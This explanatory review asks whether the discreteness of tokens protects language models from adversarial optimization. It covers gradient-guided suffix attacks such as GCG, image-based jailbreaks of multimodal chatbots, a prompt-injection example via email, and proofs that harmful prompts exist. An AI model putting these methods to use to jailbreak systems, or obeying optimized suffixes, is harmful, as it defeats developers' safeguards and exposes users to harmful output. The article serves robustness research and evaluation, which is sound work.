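# Does the discreteness of language protect AI models against adversarial optimization?

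## Why discrete text might be harder to attack than images

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model go wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, traces early cases to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers demonstrated them against the simple classifiers then used in spam filters. Image recognition made the problem famous. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures.

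People attack image classifiers using adversarial optimization, in which an algorithm repeatedly measures how far an input is from causing the mistake they want and changes the input slightly to get closer. For years, this approach worked poorly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers attributed this to the fact that an image can change by very small amounts, whereas text is discrete, made of separate units with nothing in between. The question is whether that difference protects language models, and if so, for how long.

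### A gradient attack on one picture

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each color. It computes a score for every possible label, and the attacker uses those scores to compute a loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly on the correct label. Every step from pixels to loss is smooth arithmetic, so an attacker who has the network can run the calculation backwards once to get the gradient. The gradient shows how much the loss would change if each number in the picture were increased slightly.

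Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on this, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \,\text{loss})$$

The attack changes every pixel value by the same tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In one demonstration, ε was 0.007, and the network classified a panda as a gibbon (the labels appear in a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)).

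Goodfellow and colleagues argued that changes as small as 0.007 per pixel matter because they add up. For example, suppose a toy classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.1 and sums the results. Changing one pixel by 0.007 shifts the sum by only 0.0007, but changing every pixel in the damaging direction shifts it by 7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.07, a hundredth as much. In a real but simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a larger step of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a more effective method, which takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

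Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports the result stated in its title.

### Why nobody can nudge a token by 0.01

A language model reads and writes tokens, fixed units that may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model's vocabulary is the full list of these tokens, typically tens of thousands. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "studying", which might be a single token or might be split into "study" and "ing".

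A neural network can only do arithmetic, so tokens must be converted to numbers. Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "sat" and "ran". The one-hot vector for "dog" is (0, 1, 0, 0), which has one place for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the place for "dog" and 0 elsewhere. The model multiplies this vector by a table, which picks out the row for "dog". That row is the token's embedding, the list of real numbers that the rest of the network works on. In this example, the embedding of "dog" is (0.7, 0.6) and the embedding of "cat" is (0.9, 0.2). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

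From the embedding onward, the network is as smooth for text as it is for an image, so an attacker who has the network can compute a gradient. Suppose the gradient points from "dog" toward (0.71, 0.59), and the attacker moves there. No token has that embedding, so no typed text can produce it. The nearest token is still "dog", so rounding changes nothing. Reaching "cat" takes a jump of about 0.45, and the gradient at "dog" is a poor guide over that distance. Optimizing the one-hot vector has the same problem. The vector (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0) represents a mixture of 1% "cat" and 99% "dog", which the network can process but a user cannot submit. In a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a developer of one of the best-known text attacks said such gradients measure the effect of adding "a little bit of a token", which you can't do. The speaker added that a freely optimized embedding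 has probability zero of landing on a real word.

Pixels are discrete too. An image file typically stores each value as one of 256 levels, and the 0.007 in the panda example was the size of the smallest bit in that encoding. Attackers can treat pixels as continuous because the levels are close together and in order, so level 121 has almost the same effect as level 120. Token numbers have no such order, so token 4,017 could be "river" and token 4,018 a closing bracket. Text is harder for attackers to work with because its steps are large and its tokens have no natural order that would identify near neighbors.

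*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) lists another difficulty besides the missing gradient: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, so an attacker cannot easily keep a change small. This is mostly no longer a problem for attacks on chatbots. As Jain and colleagues point out, nobody inspects the inputs by eye, so there is little value in making an attack invisible. The attacker can fill the prompt with gibberish, whereas someone attacking an image model must keep a picture of a panda looking like a panda.

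### The attack problem and its size

In the standard formulation the attacker appends an adversarial suffix to a prompt, a short sequence of tokens that an algorithm chooses. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write attack algorithms, defines the problem this way. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the vocabulary, $V$ its size, $x$ a suffix of $L$ tokens from it, and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ the target, the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The attacker looks for the $x$ that minimizes the token-forcing loss:

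$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\,(t_i \mid \text{context}(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

context(x) is everything the model reads before it answers, including the suffix. Each term uses the probability of the next target token given the earlier ones. If the target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.01 and 0.5, the loss is 4.6 + 0.7 = 5.3. A suffix that raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.33, and the model then produces the whole target with probability 0.72.

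The text an attacker optimizes for can be much shorter than the answer they want. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) targets only the opening words of a compliant reply, because a model that starts by agreeing will usually continue. The loss therefore measures how likely those opening words are, as a proxy for a harmful answer.

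A suffix of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁴. Testing a trillion of them per second would take more than 10⁷⁴ years. Jain and colleagues put the budget that Zou and colleagues used at 513,000 model evaluations. In this example, that is too few even to try every single-token swap in one suffix (20 positions times 49,999 alternatives, or about a million).

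A search space this large does not by itself protect a model. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are about 10^71,820 possible pictures, yet the fast gradient sign method finds a damaging one directly. The difficulty of an attack depends on whether the attacker has something to guide the search and on how common successful inputs are. If one suffix in a billion worked, there would be about 10^85 working suffixes, and random guessing would find one after about a billion tries.

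Letting an attacker make larger changes to an image can only help the attack, and it takes no extra computation. A longer text suffix also allows more solutions, but it spreads a fixed number of trials over a much larger space. Jain and colleagues note that this tradeoff may not favor the attacker when the attack relies partly on random search.

### Attackers, access and scoring

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish two common kinds of attack on language models by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party targets a model that an honest user is relying on. For example, an assistant might read the user's email and find a message containing instructions that divert it from its task. An optimized suffix can be used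 in either kind of attack.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. (NIST defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data.) An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with probabilities.

Attack success rates, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behavior, are often not comparable across papers because researchers choose their own definitions of success. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label, but success against a chatbot is harder to define. Rando and colleagues describe a shift from crude phrase matching to using another language model as a judge, and report that many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Carlini and colleagues checked whether the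 output contained a word from a list of toxic words, and found that one chatbot produced the word and then said it was kidding.

### The argument for protection

Put together from these pieces, the case that discreteness protects language models has four steps.

1. The strongest attacks on neural networks follow gradients through continuous inputs.
2. Text admits only whole tokens.
3. Without that route, attackers are left with search too weak to find harmful inputs.
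4. So text is protected.

Results in computer vision support premise 1. Rando and colleagues write that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed humans and consistently found the worst cases. Continuity helps even an attacker who can't access the gradients, because they can estimate them by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

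Premise 2 describes the interface, and it is hard to dispute for a model that accepts only text. But many models now also accept images, which give the attacker a continuous input as well as a discrete one. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used images to attack such models successfully where the text attacks of the time had failed.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, which has respectable support. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) names optimization over discrete tokens as a central difficulty of attacking text, and Rando and colleagues call the search "extremely inefficient and close to random search". But premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, which limits only what the attacker can submit. Someone with the weights can still compute the gradient at the one-hot vectors and use it to guide the search, as the 2023 method GCG (Greedy Coordinate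 Gradient) does when it shortlists token swaps and then tests them. Premise 3 describes how good search methods are at a given time, so a better method could make it false without any change to the models.

There is also a gap between 3 and 4. According to Rando and colleagues, the best attacks on language models often came from human experts, who used role-play, long conversations and social engineering that no optimizer could find. If people can write working jailbreaks by hand, text itself is not protected, and the argument could establish at most protection against optimization. Rando and colleagues do not consider even that good news, because developers cannot measure how their systems behave in the worst case if automatic search is weak.

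### What "protected" could mean

Text might be harder to attack than images because few or no harmful text inputs exist. This would be a property of the model, so better attack algorithms would not change it. Producing harmful token sequences by any method, however slow, would refute this explanation.

The claim that discrete text is harder to attack could also mean that harmful inputs exist but no realistic amount of computation will find them. Encryption rests on a similar claim, since an eavesdropper could in principle find the key by trying every possibility. Cryptographers can often prove such claims under stated conditions. NIST observes that no comparable security proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. A single attack that works reliably on an ordinary computing budget would disprove the claim for the model it targets.

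The most modest version of the claim is that attackers can find harmful text inputs but need more computation than they would for images. Jain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that GCG required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, where a single gradient evaluation can be enough. They proposed measuring attackers by how much computation they can use, and asked whether anyone could certify a minimum amount needed to break a given defense.

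A failed attack is compatible with all of these, so on its own it cannot decide between them.

The high cost of a successful attack is a lasting barrier only if it stays above what attackers can spend. Better algorithms and cheaper computing lower that cost, while defenders try to raise it and attackers' budgets may grow. Jain and colleagues wrote that discreteness had been "only a temporary roadblock" to attacking language models at all, but they would not predict whether text optimizers would stay weak. They thought that could change quickly or not at all.

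A millionfold cost gap between text and image attacks would close in 20 years if the cost of text attacks halved every year, and in six if it fell tenfold every year. But attackers don't need the gap to close. An image attack costs almost nothing, so a text attack can cost a hundred thousand times as much and still be affordable. The 2023 figure was hours of work on several GPUs for one string, which is inconvenient but not much of an obstacle for a determined criminal.

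Text models might also be harder to attack for reasons unrelated to tokens, such as developers training them to resist attacks or keeping their weights secret. A text model's robustness is therefore not evidence that discreteness protects it. To show that discreteness helps, one would have to compare how hard the same model is to attack through its tokens and through its embeddings.

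## Whether harmful token sequences exist, and whether failing to find them means anything

Carlini and colleagues tried the leading text attacks of early 2023 on Vicuna, an open chatbot model that its developers had fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. The attacks mostly failed, either because no harmful input existed, in which case the model was safe, or because the attacks were too weak to find one.

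### Thirty tokens against Vicuna

The attacker could choose 30 tokens inside the user's message and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Chat software adds its own markers after the user's message, which makes the attack much harder because the attacker does not control the text directly before the reply.

Carlini and colleagues tested two methods: ARCA, which searches over tokens directly, and GBDA, which optimizes mixtures of tokens and then converts them to text. For comparison, they also attacked GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training, and LLaMA, the model Vicuna is built on. The table shows the success rates with the 30 tokens placed before or after the user's question.

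| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

A low attack success rate in this experiment is weak evidence that a model is robust. ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA when its tokens came before the question, even though LLaMA had no safety training. The low success rates in the Vicuna row may therefore not be due to safety training.

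Nor is 8% zero. In those cases ARCA did find token sequences that made Vicuna produce the toxic phrase, although the scoring was loose.

### Testing the attack on problems with known answers

To find out whether the attacks were too weak, Carlini and colleagues gave them problems that they knew had solutions. They built each one from GPT-2 as follows:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, for example one ending in "Barack".
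2. Put many different short token sequences in front of it and record which token GPT-2 predicts next. They tried every possible sequence where they could, and a million random ones where there were too many. After "Barack" the prediction is almost always "Obama".
3. Look for a rare exception. If the sequence in front is "The first name [", GPT-2 is likely to predict a closing bracket instead. They chose exceptions with a frequency of about one in a million.
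4. Give the attack the Wikipedia text and the rare token, and ask it to find any sequence that produces that token.

Brute force had already found a solution to every problem, so a strong enough attack would score 100%. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. Letting the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed adds solutions but also enlarges the search. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA reached 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

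At these success rates, a failed attack is only weak evidence that no harmful input exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a harmful input exists for some model, and ARCA then fails to find one. If ARCA finds existing solutions 11.1% of the time, that chance drops only to about 47%. With GBDA, it drops to about 49%. The figures for Vicuna would probably be even closer to 50%, because Carlini and colleagues expected aligned models to be harder to attack than GPT-2.

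The test is limited because brute force can only supply problems whose solutions are fairly common. Harmful inputs to a well-trained chatbot might be far rarer than one in a million, so an attack could pass the test and still miss them. Carlini and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement. The test also cannot show that Vicuna has harmful inputs in the cases where the attacks failed, because the solutions were for GPT-2 and the target tokens were harmless.

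### What the image attacks added

The same researchers attacked models that accept images as well as text. These models convert a picture into a series of embeddings, which the language model processes alongside those of the text. The attack started from random noise and followed the gradient for up to 500 steps, with the same kind of toxic phrase as its target. It succeeded 100% of the time on every model they tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The researchers did not restrict the attack to small changes to the picture, but the changes turned out to be small anyway.

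Mini GPT-4 is the most informative of these because its developers added vision to Vicuna without changing the language model. Text attacks on Vicuna succeeded at most 8% of the time, while image attacks on Mini GPT-4 succeeded 100% of the time. This is close to comparing attacks on the same model through its tokens and through its embeddings, although an image also gives the attacker many more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do.

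Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might make aligned text-only models produce harmful output too. Their reasons were that embeddings that cause harmful output clearly exist, and that the text attacks of the time missed solutions known to exist. Zou and colleagues' GCG method confirmed the conjecture later the same year.

Still, the embeddings that break a model may be far from those of any real text, so their existence does not prove that a harmful token sequence exists. Tokens may give the attacker too little control to break the model.

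### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this using control theory, the branch of engineering about steering a system to a desired state. They call an output reachable if some prompt within a length limit makes the model produce it. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to 10 tokens that, when put in front of a passage, would make the model produce one chosen token next. They used GCG for all but the shortest prompts.

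The search found a prompt that made the target token the model's most likely next token over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the article. It succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model itself rated most likely. For Falcon-7b, it succeeded 46% of the time when targets were chosen uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so that most were very unlikely. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

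The other 54% may or may not be reachable. Bhargava and colleagues note that a search can only give a lower bound on what is reachable, which is also why ARCA's failures were weak evidence about Vicuna. They also proved an upper bound by showing that no prompt of a given length can produce some outputs of a single attention layer, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. The bound loosens in proportion to the number of tokens the attacker controls. But it covers only one layer, not a whole model, and it doesn't show whether discreteness protects models, because it would apply equally to an attacker who could choose any embeddings up to a certain size. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, still pairs prompts found by search with theoretical upper bounds for attention.

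### Counting bits of control

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, directly measured how much less control an attacker gets from changing tokens than from changing activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. In the activation attacks, the attacker changed the embeddings at the first few positions of a text, before the rest of the network processed them. The goal was to make the model continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence the attacker could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of positions attacked. Fort calls the number of output tokens controlled per attacked position the attack multiplier, κ.

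A simple count of bits leads to a formula for κ. Each position holds *d* numbers, and the computer stores each number in *p* bits, so the attacker controls *dp* bits per position. Specifying one output token from a vocabulary of *V* takes log₂*V* bits. Suppose the attacker must control χ bits of input to fix one bit of output, a quantity Fort calls the attack resistance. Then κ output tokens require χκ log₂*V* bits of input. Setting that equal to the *dp* bits available gives:

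$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

The smallest model in the main series, Pythia-70M, has *d* = 512, *p* = 16 and *V* of about 50,000. One position therefore holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and one output token takes 15.6 bits. If every input bit controlled one output bit (χ = 1), a single position would control 525 output tokens. Fort measured 24.2 tokens, so χ is about 21.7, and the attacker needs about 1/24 of one position's activations for each output token.

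With tokens, the attacker controls only 15.6 bits per position instead of 8,192. If χ stayed the same, the multiplier should fall by the same ratio, to 0.0019 of its value for activations. Fort tested this by going through the attack positions one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each and keeping the best. The attack needed about 8.3 attack tokens per output token, a multiplier of 0.12. The measured ratio is 0.12 / 24.2, or 0.0050, 2.6 times the prediction.

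Fort's introduction says the two attacks are within a factor of 2 of each other, but the correct figure is 2.6, as the paper's results table shows. The paper also gives the number of possible activations at one position as 2²⁰⁴⁸. It should be 2⁸¹⁹², because each of the 512 numbers can take 2¹⁶ values, not 16. This error doesn't affect the predicted ratio, which Fort calculated from the correct 8,192 bits.

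By this measure, an attacker gets about 200 times less control from a token than from the activations at one position. Fort concludes that tokenization is in some sense "a very powerful defense". Per bit, though, tokens were 2.6 times more effective than activations. Fort attributes this to training, which exposes models to tokens but not to arbitrary activations.

Some of the 200-fold difference may also come from the search. Fort's method went through the positions once and never revisited an earlier choice, so a better search might need fewer than 8.3 tokens per output token on this model. An attacker who wants to be able to produce every possible output still needs at least about one, because a suffix of *L* tokens has only *V*ᴸ possible values and can therefore lead to at most *V*ᴸ outputs.

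Attackers usually want the opening words of a compliant reply, not arbitrary text, and the model may already give those words a fairly high probability. Suppose the model gives the two tokens of an opening probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, or one in 200 overall. Making that opening certain takes log₂200 = 7.6 bits, about half of what one random token takes. At Fort's rate of 8.3 input bits per output bit, that is four attack tokens. At the same rate, the 312 bits in a 20-token suffix are enough to force an opening with a starting probability of about one in 200 billion. This extrapolates roughly from a tiny model with no safety training, and Fort expects that training against attacks would change χ. But it suggests that 20 tokens are not obviously too few.

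*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, by Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), supports measuring the target by its improbability. The researchers optimized one embedding so that an unmodified model would reproduce a given text from it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose but only 792 tokens of random words. The total reduction in the model's uncertainty differed by only about 7% between the two cases, so predictable text takes less control per token.

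Their results for Pythia-1.4B, which Fort also tested, give an attack resistance χ of about 15, based on 139 random tokens from one embedding. This is close to Fort's 16. For the newer Llama-3.1-8B, with *d* = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, χ is about 5. The success criteria differ somewhat, but the newer model seems considerably easier to control through its embeddings. None of these studies measured whether it is also easier to control through tokens.

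χ is not a constant of nature, then. Even among Fort's own models it ranged from 15 to 49. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) attributes the high capacity of single embeddings to how easily they steer the model's attention, and not to any dense encoding of the text's meaning. If that is right, counting the bits in an embedding is a crude guide to how much an attacker can do with it.

### Tokens and embeddings aimed at the same target

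In Fort's experiments, the activation and token attacks used very different search methods. Akar's bachelor's thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (August 2026), offers a more direct comparison. Akar started with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model toward some behavior, in this case answering in German, when added to its activations. Akar then tried to find a 20-token suffix that would produce the same activations without any tampering inside the model.

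Akar searched for the suffix in two ways, both times trying to match the same target activations. The discrete search used real tokens and a modified GCG, with 250 steps of 512 candidates each. The soft search used 20 freely adjustable embeddings and 150 steps of ordinary gradient descent. The table shows how many of 30 English prompts got a German answer at two strengths of the steering vector.

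| Model | Steering strength | Soft suffix | Discrete suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.67% | 53.33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.33% | 80.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.33% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.00% | 96.7% |

At strength 1.0 the soft suffixes did clearly better, and Akar attributes the difference to the restriction to tokens. At strength 2.0 the soft suffixes lost nearly all of their advantage on Gemma and did worse on Qwen. Akar found that the soft suffixes for Qwen often led to empty replies, probably because the stronger vector pushed the activations to values the model could not handle.

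The gap at strength 1.0 could come from a lack of capacity, meaning that no 20 tokens do the job, or from a search that missed the ones that do. For the behavior itself, capacity was not the problem. At strength 2.0 the discrete search found suffixes that produced German on 26 of Gemma's 30 prompts. Those suffixes were equally available at strength 1.0, where the search got German on only 16. (Twenty tokens are also plenty to write "Please answer in German".)

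It is less clear whether any tokens could match the *activations* as well as the soft suffix did. The strength-1.0 search had a different target, so it may have come as close to that target as tokens can and still not produced German. Running the model at higher numerical precision raised the discrete result on Gemma from 53% to 70%, which hints that the search had been missing better tokens, but Akar notes that the difference is within the variation between repeated runs. Most of the results come from a single run on 30 prompts.

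Akar also tried replacing each soft token with the nearest real one, but none of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer. That rules out rounding as a way to find good tokens, but they may exist elsewhere.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under assumptions that fit common models, that adding a steering vector almost surely moves a model's activations to a point that no prompt can reach exactly. A model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible prompts, and each prompt produces one set of activations, so prompts reach only isolated points in a continuous space.

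An attacker can succeed without matching the target activations exactly, because a model picks the same next token over a range of activations. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. In their experiments, some prompts produced much the same behavior as steering while moving the activations further from the steered ones, so text can produce the same behavior through different activations.

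Carlini and colleagues' known-solution test would show whether a failure here comes from the search or from a limit on what token sequences can produce. One could record the activations that a real 20-token suffix produces, then run the discrete search to find a suffix that matches them. A perfect solution would exist by construction, so any shortfall would be due to the search.

### A proof that harmful prompts exist

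*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a harmful prompt must exist for any model with even a slight tendency to misbehave. The proof does not involve searching for the prompt.

They score every sentence for some behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then make three assumptions:

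- The model's probability distribution over text, P, is a mixture of a bad part and a good part: P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The weight α of the bad part can be tiny but not zero.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text written by the bad part, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose natural logarithm is greater than β.
- The bad part has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever prompt comes before.

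Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the mixture is producing the text. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5. Each sentence from the bad part multiplies the odds that the bad part is the source by about e⁵, or 148. After four sentences the odds are roughly 1 to 2, and after five they are about 72 to 1, so the model continues almost entirely as the bad part would. With ε = 0.1, the formula also gives five sentences. Safety training that made α a million times smaller would raise the number of sentences needed by only about three.

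Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behavior and sampled prompts from the copy. The chat model's behavior shifted after about three sentences of these prompts, roughly as the theory predicted. The behaviors were fairly mild, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration, and getting a model to help with a serious crime might be quite different.

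The proof's assumptions are its weakest point. It requires the model's distribution to contain a bad part that stays bad after any prompt, even one full of polite refusals, and it is not obvious that a real model contains such a part. Any distribution can be split into two parts mathematically, and a language model gives every sequence of tokens at least some probability, so harmful text is never strictly impossible, but these facts don't guarantee that either part would stay bad after every prompt.

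The parts must also stay distinguishable as the text gets longer. If developers train a model to respond well to hostile text, the good part also assigns such text a higher probability, which makes it weaker evidence for the bad part. This lowers β in the formula and lengthens the required prompt. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of the result still holds if β shrinks slowly. In their measurements on Llama 2, however, β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the original. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out.

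They also acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the next sentence, so it does not ensure a long and useful harmful answer. Nor does it limit how long the prompt may need to be, and they note that capping prompt length could in theory protect a model.

The proof constructs the prompt by sampling ordinary sentences from the bad part of the model, without using gradients or searching over tokens. An attacker with a good stand-in for that part could do the same, however hard it is to optimize over discrete tokens.

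## Whether the search is intractable in principle

Harmful token sequences exist for at least some models, so any protection has to come from the difficulty of finding them. The strongest claim about that difficulty is that a suffix that works is as hard to find as an encryption key. Both kinds of guess are quick to test, and a suffix takes only one run of the model to check, but that doesn't make the two searches equally hard.

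### Attacking a text classifier can be as hard as Subset Sum

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

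*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that attacking text is NP-hard in general. In the paper's setup, each word of a document has a short list of allowed replacements, and the attacker may change up to *m* words to push a classifier toward the wrong label.

The proof rewrites Subset Sum, a known NP-hard problem, as an attack on a classifier. Subset Sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. For the list 3, 7, 12, 20 and the target 19, the answer is yes, because 7 + 12 = 19. In the corresponding attack, the words of a four-word document have the embeddings 3, 7, 12 and 20, and the attacker can replace any of them with a word whose embedding is 0. The classifier adds up the embeddings, and the attacker wants the total as close as possible to 19. Anyone who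 could always find the best replacements could therefore solve Subset Sum.

The classifier in this proof is extremely simple. The attacker's loss is the squared distance from 19, which is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl. If the attacker could choose any embeddings, they could follow the gradient straight to the bottom. Discreteness alone turns an easy problem into an NP-hard one. (The formula in the paper's appendix maximizes the distance, which would be easy here, but the argument works if the attacker minimizes it.)

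NP-hardness is a point in favor of protection, but it describes the worst case as inputs grow without limit. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm finds the best attack on every possible classifier and document, but one could still find attacks on nearly every classifier that people use. This proof also requires embeddings with more digits as the document gets longer, because a standard method solves Subset Sum quickly when the numbers are small. Real models, however, store numbers at a fixed precision. An attacker can also use any suffix that works, even if it isn't the best one.

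### When greedy search is good enough

A greedy search makes whichever single change helps most, keeps it and repeats. Lei and colleagues showed that this comes with a guarantee when the attacker's objective is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. Let *f*(*S*) be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set *S*. Then *f* is submodular if, whenever *X* is contained in *Y* and the word *w* is in neither:

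$$f(X \cup \{w\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{w\}) - f(Y)$$

For example, suppose the attacker wants a classifier to rate the review "lovely quick lunch" as negative, and each word has one possible replacement.

| Words changed | Points toward "negative" |
|---|---|
| lovely | 4 |
| quick | 3 |
| lunch | 3 |
| lovely, quick | 5 |
| lovely, lunch | 5 |
| quick, lunch | 6 |
| all three | 6 |

Changing "quick" adds 3 points on its own but only 1 point after "lovely" has changed. An attacker who may change two words and searches greedily starts with "lovely" and ends up with 5 points, while the best pair gives 6.

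If the objective is submodular and never falls as the attacker changes more words, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible score, or about 63%. Suppose the attacker may make *m* changes. At any stage, adding all *m* changes from the best solution would close the remaining gap to the best score. Because returns diminish, at least one of those changes closes at least 1/*m* of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice is at least as good. After *m* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*m* of its original size, which is always less than 1/*e*. For a 100-word document with ten changes and one possible replacement per word, greedy search tests 955 sets of words instead of 17 trillion.

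Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified classifiers. One is a convolutional network, which scans text through a small window. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and every allowed replacement must raise the score. The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, and its entire memory must be a single number. Modern chatbots fit neither description. Two tokens in a suffix may have no effect separately and a large effect together, which is the opposite of the diminishing returns that submodularity requires. Even where the guarantee holds, 63% of the best score may not be enough. If the best attack raises the probability of the wrong label to 75%, greedy search might reach only 47% and leave the label unchanged.

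Greedy search still worked on classifiers that the theorems don't cover. Lei and colleagues attacked a recurrent network with 512 hidden units by rewording sentences and replacing individual words. The network's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 16.5% at detecting fake news and from 99.7% to 31.1% at detecting spam. In a separate test on a convolutional network, they changed only words and used the gradient to choose which ones to try. This method fooled the network on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for plain greedy search and 12.8% for a method that relied on the gradient alone. It also took about a fifth as long as plain greedy search.

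NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, algorithms could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Cryptography needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a cipher is useless if most of its keys are easy to find. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow argues that AI is already delivering many of the benefits of P = NP without breaking cryptography. Ordinary problems have structure that a search can exploit. Cryptographers design ciphers to have as little of this structure as possible, but nobody designed language models that way.

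### Attackers with limited computing time

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved that limits on computation cannot protect a classifier in a broad class of problems. In these problems, each input is a list of *n* coordinates drawn independently, and the classifier already misclassifies some fixed share of ordinary inputs. A polynomial-time attacker can then cause an error on almost every input by changing roughly √*n* coordinates. The attacker needs only black-box access to the classifier and the ability to draw random inputs and look up correct labels.

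Coin flips show where √*n* comes from. Suppose the input is 10,000 flips and the classifier makes a mistake whenever at least 5,050 are heads, which happens about 16% of the time. A typical input has about 5,000 heads, so the attacker needs to change only about 50 flips, or 0.5% of the input. Random variation in the number of heads grows with √*n*, so the share of flips the attacker must change shrinks as inputs get longer.

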